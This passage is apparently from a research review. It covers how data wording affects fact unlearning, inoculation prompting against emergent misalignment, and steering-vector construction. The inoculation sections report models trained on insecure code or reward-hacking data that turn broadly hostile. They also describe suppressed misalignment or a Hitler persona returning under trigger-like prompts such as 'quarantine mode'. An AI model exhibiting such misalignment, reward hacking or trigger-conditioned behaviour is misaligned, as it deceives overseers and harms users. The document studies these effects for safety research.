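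They removed facts by gradient ascent and by a method called a *task vector*, which trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. For each method, they varied the strength of unlearning and plotted how much knowledge of the retained facts remained against how much knowledge of the targets remained, both relative to their starting levels. The area under this curve is 0.5 if both kinds of fact disappear at the same rate, and higher if the targets disappear faster. The table gives averages over four combinations of unlearning method and forget text, calculated from the reported scores.

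| How the model learned the facts | Llama 2 | Gemma 2 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence per fact | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Three paraphrases for target facts only | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Three paraphrases for retained facts only | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Three paraphrases for every fact | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Paragraphs; targets scattered among them | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Paragraphs; targets are everything about certain people | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
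| Paragraphs with one sentence per fact; targets scattered | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

In the study, paraphrasing only the target facts made unlearning less selective in 19 of 20 comparisons across models and datasets. Paraphrasing only the retained facts helped or made no difference. Paraphrasing both helped slightly, but the extra text may account for part of the gain.

The other finding, about mixed passages, is stronger. When the targets were scattered among paragraphs, unlearning was hardly selective. When gradient ascent had reduced the average probability of the target facts to 0.1 in Llama 2, the average for retained facts had fallen from about 0.46 to 0.11. Adding a retain loss to gradient ascent raised the area under the curve only to between 0.52 and 0.56. Weaker initial knowledge of the facts can't explain this, because the models trained on paragraphs began with about the same knowledge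 as those trained on single sentences.

The last row of the table is the closest these experiments come to controlling for length. Its paragraphs also cover everything about one person, but they give each fact its own sentence. They are probably longer than the others because they repeat names that a flowing paragraph would mention once. Unlearning was still more selective on average in all three models, so the difference came from how the facts were interwoven, not from how much text surrounded them.

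The forget sets in these runs were single sentences, each about one fact, so they resemble the separated paragraphs more than the flowing ones. Some of the improvement may come from that resemblance.

Developers can use this result only if they control a model's training text. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping likely targets for removal apart from other material, although requests are hard to predict. Writing one fact per sentence doesn't require predicting them, but it would make the training data rather stilted.

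### What longer text can add

The 2025 version of the study also varied the forget set, and here the longer texts did better. Wu and colleagues compared the exact texts the model had learned from, one new sentence per fact, and three new sentences per fact. For models trained on paragraphs, the exact texts were whole paragraphs, including any facts the model was supposed to keep. These are the areas under the curve for Llama 2:

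| Forget text | Scattered targets, gradient ascent | Scattered targets, task vector | Whole people, gradient ascent | Whole people, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| One new sentence per fact | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Three new sentences per fact | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The original paragraphs gave the best result in every column, and the same was true of the two other models in that version. This is expected when the model should forget everything in a paragraph, but surprising when it should keep most of the facts, because the loss then directly penalizes those facts too. A likely explanation is that the model recalls these facts through the paragraph, so a short sentence in new words reaches the target less directly. The scores for scattered targets are still so close to 0.5 that none of these forget sets would be much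 use in practice.

For models that had learned from separate sentences, forget sets with three new sentences per fact did at least as well as sets with one in 15 of 16 comparisons. With gradient ascent, both sets used the same range of training steps, and the improvement was at most 0.04. The improvement was often larger with task vectors, but there the larger set also meant more training. The gain with gradient ascent is modest evidence that wider coverage makes forgetting more selective even without more training steps.

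Two of the token-weighting studies found that a forget loss can also cover too few tokens. Wan and colleagues extended the loss to two tokens on either side of each selected one because this helped remove the whole phrase. When Wu and Zhou reduced their selection from 20% of the tokens to 10%, the model didn't forget the facts completely. A name can span several tokens, and a model that still produces most of them can often supply the rest.

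Longer text thus helps when the extra words contain more of the target or recreate the context in which the model learned it, but none of the results shows a benefit from padding. Zhu and colleagues' textbook chapters, which sometimes removed more than a list of key facts did, are an example of useful length.

### Testing length on its own

None of these unlearning studies varies only the length of the forget examples. Token weighting changes the loss but not the text, and the paragraph experiments change which facts appear together. Kim and Kim shortened their rationales, but the model is supposed to learn to produce rationales, so their result is weak evidence about shortening text it is supposed to forget.

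Researchers could test this directly by teaching a model invented facts and writing forget answers of 10, 20 and 40 tokens, each with the same five fact-bearing tokens. If the extra words come after the fact and every token has equal weight, a longer answer only adds terms to the loss, because language models process text from left to right and later words can't affect how the model predicts the fact. Putting the extra words before the fact and giving weight only to the five fact-bearing tokens would mean that a longer answer only adds context.

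The extra words would need three versions: neutral filler, other facts about the same person that the model should keep, and details that support the target fact. The filler would have to vary between examples, or it would become boilerplate. The loss should also be summed over tokens rather than averaged, so that the fact's tokens have the same weight however long the answer is.

The researchers would compare models that have forgotten the target equally well. If adding neutral filler after the target fact increases the damage, long examples are harmful because of their extra loss terms, and weighting tokens or shortening answers should help. If the damage grows only when the extra words state facts worth keeping, developers can keep long examples that don't mix targets with other knowledge. Supporting details might reduce the damage if they let the model forget the target in fewer steps.

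## Whether training instructions should be fixed or reworded

Most of the repeated wording discussed so far got into training data by accident, but developers who add an instruction to their examples repeat it on purpose, because it is easiest to put the same sentence in front of every example. One such instruction is an inoculation prompt, which asks for an unwanted trait during training only. The instruction could influence training through its meaning, its repetition, or both. Rewording it from one example to the next could undo some of the benefit if the repetition matters, but not if only the meaning does.

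### Learning capital letters without learning Spanish

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrate the method with two harmless traits. They wanted a model to write in capital letters, but in all their examples the assistant wrote in capitals and in Spanish. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took school mathematics questions from GSM8K and had GPT-4o rewrite the worked answers in capitalised Spanish.
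2. They added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every example and left the questions and answers alone.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the result in the usual way.
4. They removed the system prompt and tested the model on 100 general chat requests.

A model trained without the added sentence answered the chat requests in Spanish, in capitals. The model trained with it almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. A model trained with an instruction to capitalise instead wrote in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

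The separation was not perfect, since the Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 worse at learning to write in capitals. In a repeat with a small Qwen model, the result depended on the test prompt. The model answered in capitalised English 35% of the time under "You are a helpful assistant" and 75% with "Be concise" added.

The method is mainly used against *emergent misalignment*, which is broad harmful behaviour that a model picks up from narrow harmful data. For example, GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code also gives hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples nearly eliminated those answers, but the model still wrote insecure code. The same sentence worked for two other datasets, one that showed *reward hacking* (gaming the way an answer is scored) and one that only expressed odd tastes in art and music.

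### Why an instruction to misbehave might help

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising. Suppose a model gives the first Spanish word of an answer a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The push on the word's score again depends on one minus its probability, which falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so the model has little left to learn about Spanish. The capital letters are as surprising as before.

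Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, turn this idea into a formula. Let $T^*$ be the level of a trait that the training data reward, and $T_s$ the level the untrained model already shows when it receives the instruction $s$. After training with the instruction, the trait changes under ordinary prompts by

$$k\,(T^* - T_s),$$

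where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over once the instruction is gone. With $T^*=100$ and $k=0.8$, an instruction that elicits nothing lets the trait rise by 80 points, and one that elicits 90 lets it rise by only 8.

The formula also predicts side effects. In one test, the researchers wanted GPT-4.1 mini to learn empathy but not playfulness from answers that had both. Asking for playful answers already made the untrained model more empathetic, so training with that instruction kept it from learning either trait.

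A second explanation is that the model learns the unwanted trait, but only as a response to the instruction. Removing the instruction then hides the trait without eliminating it. If so, any fixed sentence could work, even an irrelevant one, and the model could tie wanted traits to it as well as unwanted ones.

Tan and colleagues found some evidence for the first explanation. They taught a Qwen model to speak German under the prompt "You are Alice" and Spanish under "You are Bob", then trained it on German answers preceded by "You are Alice". The model still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the earlier lesson about Alice, the same prompt didn't stop the model from speaking German as Bob. The words were identical, so the difference came from what the model already associated with them. A similar test with capitals gave weaker results.

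### "Malicious", "evil" and other small changes

Tan and colleagues compared four short instructions on the insecure code data. The two that included the word "malicious" reduced emergent misalignment to nearly zero. "You are evil" helped much less, even though most people would consider it a close paraphrase. Another test suggests that single words can matter more than the request they appear in. An instruction to hate owls stopped a model from becoming fond of owls, while an instruction to love birds did not.

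Wichers and colleagues saw similar sensitivity when they trained a small Gemma model on conversations in which the user's answer to a mathematics problem was always right. The training instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced how often the model later agreed with wrong answers, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly failed to reduce agreement, so the two seem to be separate traits in the model.

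A more specific instruction is better up to a point. In another experiment, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings in the training data, and the researchers didn't want the model to rely on that pattern. These were the effects of different instructions:

- Stating that reviews in the ambiance category have higher ratings worked better than a vaguer reference to reviews "about ambiance".
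- Stating the pattern worked better than telling the model to give such reviews a higher rating.
- Listing the exact ratings for each kind of review worked slightly worse.
- Naming the wrong category, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse.

Intuition is a poor guide to these differences, so Wichers and colleagues recommend trying candidate instructions on the untrained model and choosing the one that elicits the most unwanted behaviour. In four of their five tests, how much an instruction elicited the behaviour correlated with how well it later protected against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth test used a base model that didn't follow instructions, so none of the candidates elicited the behaviour, but some still protected against it.

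Training with the instruction also made two of six models more willing, as a side effect, to misbehave when asked to.

### Irrelevant and rephrased instructions

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that the effects attributed to an instruction's meaning in such experiments come partly from its repetition. In what they call *conditionalization*, a model ties whatever it learns to a pattern that was always present in training. If the pattern is missing at test time, all the learned traits weaken, including the wanted ones.

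To measure this, they repeated seven experiments from the two original papers and added two conditions. In one, every example began with an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about honey or Venus. In the other, they used many rewordings of the inoculation prompt, usually several thousand, so that no single sentence marked the training data. The table gives their own ratings of the evidence.

| Training data | Irrelevant sentence suppressed some traits | Fixed inoculation prompt suppressed both traits | Rewording brought back the wanted trait, and sometimes the unwanted one |
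|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | No, the opposite | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Reward hacking in chat | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Python problems with hard-coded answers | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasive but toxic replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

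Rewording worked best in the experiments with pairs of styles. When the researchers wanted a model to learn to write in French but not in capitals, one fixed instruction suppressed both almost completely. With enough rewordings, the model wrote in French again without the capitals. In most of the other experiments, the unwanted trait returned too. Rewording removed the protection against emergent misalignment entirely for insecure code and mostly for reward hacking.

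The irrelevant sentences had much less predictable effects than the inoculation prompts. For bad medical advice, only a sentence saying the model was a chess player had a clear effect, and it reduced the unwanted trait but not the wanted one. When the traits were writing in Spanish and in capitals, irrelevant sentences made the model express both more often outside the training task. This contradicts the simple explanation that any fixed sentence confines everything the model learns to the training context.

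The findings on wanted traits also need care because, in three of the experiments, the "wanted" trait was the narrow harmful behaviour itself, such as writing insecure code, and the unwanted trait was a consequence of learning it. Anything that slows learning will reduce both. Some instructions also called for exactly what the data taught, leaving the model almost nothing to learn. When Riché and Warncke added a more distinct wanted trait, citing sources, to two of the datasets, the fixed instruction did not reduce it. They think this may be because misalignment and toxicity make a model less likely to cite sources.

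Each data point comes from a single training run. Riché and Warncke do not claim that conditionalization explains everything, and they think most of the effect of inoculation prompting is genuine where it works well. They also accept that rewording removes the fixed cue but may make it harder for the model to learn the link between the instruction and the unwanted trait, so a drop in protection doesn't show how much of the original effect came from repetition.

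In the comments, one reader had seen irrelevant instructions work in a similar method, but was surprised that they often didn't suppress the wanted trait. The authors answered that traits shown directly in the training data may be harder to suppress than traits that only emerge from it. Another reader asked whether different rewordings would have given better results. The authors didn't know, and suggested testing ten instructions separately and then a random mixture of the ten.

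### Comparisons with placebo instructions

An instruction's relevance to the trait affects how well it protects a model, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. In tests on insecure code, Tan and colleagues found that a placebo instruction gave no protection. It closely resembled a successful instruction but left out the statement that the model's code often has subtle errors. Wichers and colleagues likewise found that unrelated instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, did much worse than relevant ones.

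*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, from 2026, compares instructions of three strengths with placebos. It uses three models of 6.9 billion parameters, two of which had documents about well-behaved AIs in their pretraining data, as in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. The strongest instruction cut emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% across the three models. Any fixed sentence might have produced some of that drop, but the relevant instructions reduced misalignment more than the placebos did.

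The study also put the instruction back at test time, and some of the protection remained. If the model had only learned to show its misalignment when the instruction was present, that protection should have disappeared. Together with the earlier placebo tests, this makes it very likely that the instruction's meaning has an effect of its own. This doesn't mean a developer can vary the wording freely, because "You are evil" also had roughly the right meaning.

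### When the suppressed trait returns

Restoring the original instruction is a poor test on its own, because "You are a malicious, evil assistant" can make even an untrained model misbehave. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) therefore also tested harmless prompts in *Conditional misalignment*. After they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, it behaved well without a system prompt but gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the untrained model nor one trained on secure code did this. The researchers call such behaviour *conditional misalignment* because it appears only when the prompt contains certain cues.

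The wording of the instruction affected how many cues could bring the trait back. In a second experiment, 90 of about 3,000 training examples gave answers that fit Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers when asked its name in that format. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced the rate to almost nothing in most runs, but putting that sentence back in the prompt raised it to nearly 100%. The prompts "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back, though the rate with the first ranged from 0% to 90% between runs.

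Training worked much better with a different instruction, to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have. This instruction suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very close to the original revived it. Both instructions were fixed, so repetition alone doesn't determine how easily the persona returns.

Varied wording doesn't prevent the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 models trained on examples in which users asked, in many different phrasings, for insecure code to use in teaching. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o models barely showed this effect. The dataset has no version with one fixed request, so it is unclear whether varying the wording helped or hurt.

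Rewording may fail to remove a cue because the model responds to something the rewordings share. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, also from 2026, found that a prompt's textual similarity to the training instruction only partly predicts whether it revives a suppressed trait. Prompts were more likely to revive it if they produced internal activations similar to those from the instruction. Even a thousand paraphrases with few words in common could share those activations.

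Other changes to the training data have reduced the problem more reliably than rewording has so far. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give false answers to trivia questions and found that adding written reasoning for why a false answer was appropriate helped considerably. With the training instruction restored, a DeepSeek model gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time, compared with 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning and 18.4% in an earlier run without it. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's lowered the rate from 21.6% to 11.6%.

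Developers can also try to repair the model afterwards. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam and Shah, 2026) treats the inoculation prompt as a learned trigger that paraphrases can set off. It reports that consistency training, which teaches a model to respond similarly to different versions of a prompt, reduces the misalignment that the trigger still causes.

### A new word for the unwanted context

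O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to create a cue that no ordinary prompt would resemble. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model to stand for a quarantine mode. They then trained the model on about 300 million tokens of documents in which AIs behave badly in this mode, for research purposes, and normally everywhere else. After general chat training, they fine-tuned it on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with system prompts that placed it in quarantine mode. The wording of these prompts varied, but each contained the new token.

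Without the token at test time, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompts but had never read the documents. Broader misalignment fell from 41% to 17%. The model still picked up harmless features of the training answers, such as writing in German.

The new token did not confine the behaviour, however. The researchers tested the model with prompts that never included the token but described a similar situation:

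| System prompt at test time | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |

The word "quarantine" alone cancelled the protection against risky advice. Before fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts produced almost no misalignment, so the words alone were not enough to cause it. Every training prompt included the same token and referred to the same situation, so the model could still learn from those shared features even when the rest of the sentence varied.

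O'Brien and colleagues also replaced the documents with ones about harmless quirks, such as relating everything to baking while in quarantine mode, or about a mode that changes nothing. These still reduced risky advice by an average of 9 percentage points and broader misalignment by 13, compared with about 32 and 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour. The documents' meaning therefore accounted for most of the reduction in risky advice but a smaller part of the reduction in broader misalignment. The results may not apply to other models, because the method did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family.

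For comparison, the researchers trained a model with ordinary inoculation prompting, using 64 paraphrases of the prompt as Riché and Warncke advise. It gave risky advice less often than the models trained on documents, showed about as much broader misalignment, and retained the harmless styles better overall. Moderate rewording can therefore leave useful protection, at least in a large model. The researchers didn't test a single fixed sentence, so the study doesn't show how much the paraphrasing reduced protection.

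### Results that would favour each choice

A developer can fix the instructions for some examples and vary them for others. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied datasets in which most examples are mixed, showing both a wanted and an unwanted trait, and 5% are clean, showing only the wanted one. They used one fixed inoculation prompt for the mixed examples and gave the clean examples varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait. They also repeated the clean examples until these made up a quarter of training.

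Across six pairs of traits, this suppressed the unwanted trait better than inoculating everything and preserved more of the wanted one on average. It kept this advantage over a version that repeated the clean examples equally often but gave them the inoculation prompt too. Without extra repetition, varied prompts on the clean examples suppressed the unwanted trait better on average than a single neutral prompt, and preserved the wanted trait about equally well. Mislabeling mixed examples as clean brings the unwanted trait back under ordinary prompts, while mislabeling clean examples as mixed does little harm.

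This is good evidence for varying the prompts on examples that show only what the developer wants. It doesn't show whether to vary the inoculation prompt itself, which stayed the same throughout. Rewording would be better if results like those for French and capitals held generally, with the wanted trait returning and the unwanted one staying away, even under related or opposite prompts. The mixture of ten instructions that Riché and Warncke proposed would be a fair test of rewording, but it would need to beat most of the ten used alone. Otherwise, the improvement might come only from a few phrasings that happened to work well.

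Fixed wording would be better if rewording brought back the wanted and unwanted traits together, as it did for insecure code, or if it let a wider range of prompts revive the unwanted trait. A developer can filter one known sentence out of users' requests far more easily than everything that resembles it. For a dangerous trait, the present results support using one relevant instruction with fixed wording, chosen by testing several. Rewording makes more sense when the fixed version has suppressed a trait the developer wanted to keep and a modest return of the unwanted trait would do little harm.

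## Whether the wording of contrast pairs changes what a steering vector does

A developer makes a steering vector by subtracting a model's average activations on the negative texts from its average activations on the positive ones, then adds the vector to the model's activations without changing its weights. The wording of the examples therefore affects the model through this subtraction rather than through a training loss. Any average difference between the two sets of texts, including an accidental one such as length, can become part of the vector. Trying a new wording takes little work, because the developer only has to recompute the vector.

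### From contrast pairs to a vector

The usual method, contrastive activation addition, starts with $n$ pairs of texts. In each pair, $x_i^+$ shows the property and $x_i^-$ doesn't. The developer runs both texts through the model, records the activation $a(x)$ at one layer, normally at the last token, and averages the differences:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[a(x_i^+) - a(x_i^-)\big].$$

While the model responds to a new prompt, the developer adds this vector to the activations at the same layer, with a number $\lambda$ that sets the strength:

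$$a'(x) = a(x) + \lambda s.$$

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two related methods. Activation addition uses the difference within a single pair, and representation engineering uses the first principal component of the pair differences, which is the direction along which they vary most.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, one for honesty and one for length. In every pair, the honest text differs from the dishonest one by $(1, 0)$ because of its honesty. If every honest text is also longer, and the extra length adds $(0, 0.8)$, the steering vector is $(1, 0.8)$. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, and here the similarity to pure honesty is

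$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+0.8^2}} \approx 0.78.$$

At strength 2, the vector moves the activations by 2 towards honesty and by 1.6 towards whatever the model associates with longer text. Matching the length of the two texts in each pair removes the length component. So does making the honest text longer in half of the pairs and shorter by the same amount in the rest, because $(1, 0.8)$ and $(1, -0.8)$ average to $(1, 0)$. Neither method cleanly separates length from a property like thoroughness, which people partly show by writing more.

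Differences that vary at random from pair to pair are less of a problem. If each pair adds an accidental difference of length 3 in its own direction, a vector from one pair has a cosine of 0.32 with the concept. Averaging $n$ pairs shrinks the accidental part to $3/\sqrt{n}$, so 89 pairs raise the cosine to 0.95. A difference in text length that every pair shares doesn't shrink. More paraphrases therefore help against random wording, but not against a habit that the writer repeats.

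### One pair or many

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, varied the number of contrast pairs for two Llama 3 models and measured how much steering damaged the models' general knowledge. The table shows the average relative change in MMLU score at steering strength 2.

| Pairs | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
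|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7% | −60.0% |
| 2 | −8.9% | −31.6% |
| 3 | −4.8% | −17.3% |
| 5 | +3.2% | −9.0% |
| 21 | +2.1% | −13.8% |
| 89 | +3.7% | −8.4% |

Most of the damage disappeared within five pairs, while the effect on the targeted behaviour levelled off at around 80 to 100 pairs. Hao and colleagues attribute the improvement to averaging, which cancels unrelated features. Differences in vector length may also contribute, because the formula they give doesn't rescale the vectors to a common length. In the example above, the vector from one pair is three times as long as the vector from 89 pairs, so the same $\lambda$ pushes the model three times as far.

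Adding pairs adds new content as well as new wording. The results are a good reason not to steer with a single pair, but they don't show how much of the improvement would come from paraphrasing one pair 89 times.

### Seven ways to present the same questions

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing templates. It used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's personality and attitudes, such as whether it would accept a change to its goals. In the simplest format, the two texts of a pair are the same question with a different answer letter at the end. The texts are therefore the same length, although the answer that one letter stands for can still be longer than the other.

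The researchers built prompts from three components: the answer letter, an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour, and five worked examples that do the same. Using one, two or all three gives seven prompt types. For each type and each set of questions, they computed a vector for a Llama 2 chat model from 250 samples, then tested it on 500 plain questions. They measured how much the vector changed the gap between the model's score for the answer that matched the behaviour and its score for the other answer.

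All seven prompt types moved the gap in the intended direction on average, and none clearly beat the others. But about a third of individual test questions moved the wrong way. That share varied more across question sets (3% to 50%) than across prompt types (29% to 43%), so what the researchers were trying to steer mattered more than the type of prompt they used.

The vectors differed much more than their effects did. Vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain this, because two vectors from the same prompt type had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with 200 or more samples.

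Some of the low cosines have little to do with wording. When the text includes the answer letter, the activation comes from just after the answer, and otherwise it comes from just before. It is fairer to compare the three types without an answer letter, since their activations all come from just before the answer. Their vectors had cosines of only 0.32 to 0.44 with one another, so whether the researchers encouraged a behaviour by instruction or by example changed the direction considerably.

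Braun and colleagues didn't measure what else the vectors changed, and they recommend testing the vectors on benchmarks such as MMLU. Two vectors with equal effects on the target behavior could harm the model's other abilities by different amounts. The study also covers only one model and one kind of question.

### What agreement among the pairs can show

The same experiments offer a way to predict which vectors will work. Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the final vector. On question sets where these similarities were higher, steering had larger effects and shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on fewer questions.

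Steering adds the same vector to every prompt. If the pairs all differ in roughly the same direction, their average approximates the change that each one needs well. If one pair differs by $(1, 0)$ and another by $(0, 1)$, the average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is shorter than either and has a cosine of 0.71 with both. If the differences are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0.2)$, the main parts cancel and the average is $(0, 0.1)$, so steering adds only the accidental part. A behaviour that the model represents differently in different situations gives scattered differences like these, and rewording the pairs may not fix that.

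But agreement can't distinguish a concept from a confound that every pair shares. In the honesty example, every difference is $(1, 0.8)$, so agreement is perfect even though the vector partly represents length. Opening every positive text with the same stock phrase could also raise the agreement score. To check for a length confound, a developer could compute one vector from the pairs whose positive text is longer and another from the rest, then test whether the two have similar effects on the model.

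### Answer letters and unfamiliar prompts

Researchers knew by 2024 that balancing contrast pairs does not remove every incidental effect of their format. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and randomised whether A or B was the answer that showed the behaviour. The differences between the two letters cancel when the pairs are averaged, so the vector should not simply favour one letter.

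Even with balanced data, the effect of steering depended on the answer letter. Vectors for accepting changes to the model's goals worked better on questions where the matching answer was B, and vectors for self-awareness worked better where it was A. In sets with yes-or-no answers, most vectors also pushed more easily towards "Yes". In some question sets, these biases explained much of the variation in steering's effect between questions. Tan and colleagues conclude that simple balancing can't fix this. Balancing removes a format cue from the average difference, but it doesn't make the model respond equally to the vector in every format.

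They also tested whether vectors from plain prompts still worked when the system prompt or the user's message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The vectors usually still worked, but their effects were weaker on average, and for some behaviours they transferred badly. Transfer was better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a problem for safety work, because developers often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

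Hao and colleagues tested a larger change of format. They applied vectors derived from multiple-choice questions to 540 more realistic questions, such as whether leaders should centralise decisions in a crisis, and saw no obvious effect on the targeted behaviours. A vector can therefore work on test questions that share its format but fail in conversation, just as refusal or forgetting can depend on the form of a request.

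### Building pairs from lists of clues

The two full responses in a contrast pair can differ in many ways at once. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as differences that a steering vector may pick up.

Giving both texts in a contrast pair the same starting point removes some of the unintended differences between them. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses templates from AxBench, a steering benchmark, in which a language model writes both responses to the same instruction. But the template for the positive response requires a connection to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". If the positive responses are less coherent on average, the vector will point partly towards incoherence, and a developer might blame the resulting damage on steering in general.

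Wang and colleagues tried to avoid such differences by using short lists of clues, as in a word-guessing game. To steer a model from "treasury" to "bank", they used a positive prompt that asks it to guess a word from *money, finance, teller, account* and a negative prompt with the clues *money, finance, bonds, reserve*. The shared clues keep both prompts on the same subject, and the other clues supply the contrast.

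The procedure is automatic. GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and four filters reduce them to about 130:

1. A program removes lists that give the answer away, contain vague clues such as "thing", or differ in length by more than two tokens.
2. GPT-4o checks whether the clues fit their words and whether the lists match in difficulty and style.
3. A simple classifier checks whether the model's activations distinguish the positive lists from the negative ones.
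4. A last step merges near-duplicates.

The researchers then built vectors for two behaviours in the same way, from clues for words such as "refusal" and "comply". Using a Llama 3.1 model, they compared these with vectors built from multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o scored how strongly each response showed the behaviour, from 0 to 2. A high score is good where the behaviour is appropriate and bad elsewhere.

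| Vector | Refusal, harmful requests | Refusal, ordinary requests | Honesty, leading claims | Honesty, ordinary opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Multiple-choice pairs | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Clue lists | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.30 |

The vectors from clue lists had a stronger effect where the researchers wanted one, caused about half as much unnecessary refusal or disagreement, and raised perplexity less. A guessing game in which nobody refuses anything can produce a better refusal vector than questions about refusal itself. This is good evidence that the way the pairs are constructed changes a vector's side effects.

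However, the two kinds of pair differ in length, task, vocabulary and source, and each clue-list vector averages three separate contrasts, so the comparison doesn't show which feature is responsible. Wang and colleagues call the results for behaviours preliminary.

Their tests of the filters come somewhat closer to wording, although they concern single words instead of behaviours. Removing the first filter, which includes the length check, lowered the average score on suitable prompts from 1.28 to 1.18 and raised it on unrelated prompts from 0.18 to 0.23. Removing the second, which includes the style check, gave 1.11 and 0.25. Removing the classifier changed the scores most, to 0.84 and 0.32. Each of the first two filters combines several checks, so length could account for none, some or all of the first filter's effect. The classifier can't replace them, because it would also accept lists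 that the model distinguishes by length.

A direct test would compute vectors from three versions of the same pairs, one with neutral filler added to the positive texts, one with filler added to the negative texts, and one with no filler. Further versions could give all the positive texts the same opening, or replace every text with a paraphrase of equal length. Every version would keep the meaning of the pairs the same, and the researchers would rescale all the vectors to the same length before comparing them. The experiments by Braun and colleagues, Hao and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues each change more than one of these features at a time.

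### Different vectors with similar effects

A test of whether wording matters would have to compare the vectors' effects on behaviour as well as their directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many different vectors produce the same behaviour, so researchers can't use behaviour to identify a unique direction for a concept.

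Their proof treats the effect of a small push as linear. If $J$ is the matrix that converts a change in activations into a change in the scores of possible next tokens, steering with $v$ changes those scores by $\lambda Jv$. Now let $v_0$ be a direction that the later layers ignore, so that $Jv_0 = 0$. Then

$$\lambda J(v+v_0) = \lambda Jv,$$

and the two vectors have the same effect. Because $J$ depends on the prompt, the vectors are fully interchangeable only if the model ignores $v_0$ for every prompt.

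If we add a third dimension to the honesty example that has no effect on the model's output, the vectors $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 5)$ do the same thing even though their cosine is only 0.20. The vector $(1, 0.8, 0)$ has a cosine of 0.78 with the first but also affects length. Two wordings may therefore produce vectors that have a low cosine but the same effect, or vectors that have a fairly high cosine even though one has a side effect.

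Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on a Llama and a Qwen model with five traits, including formality and truthfulness. They measured differences with Cohen's $d$, which divides the gap between two average scores by their typical spread, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. Adding a random perpendicular direction to a vector changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They also compared the usual averaged vectors with principal components from the same pairs. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, while $d$ stayed between about −0.25 and 0.25.

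A principal component defines a line but not which end of it is positive, so the sign of the lowest cosine depends on a further choice. If two vectors that point in nearly opposite directions give the same sentiment score, one possible explanation is that neither moved the score much.

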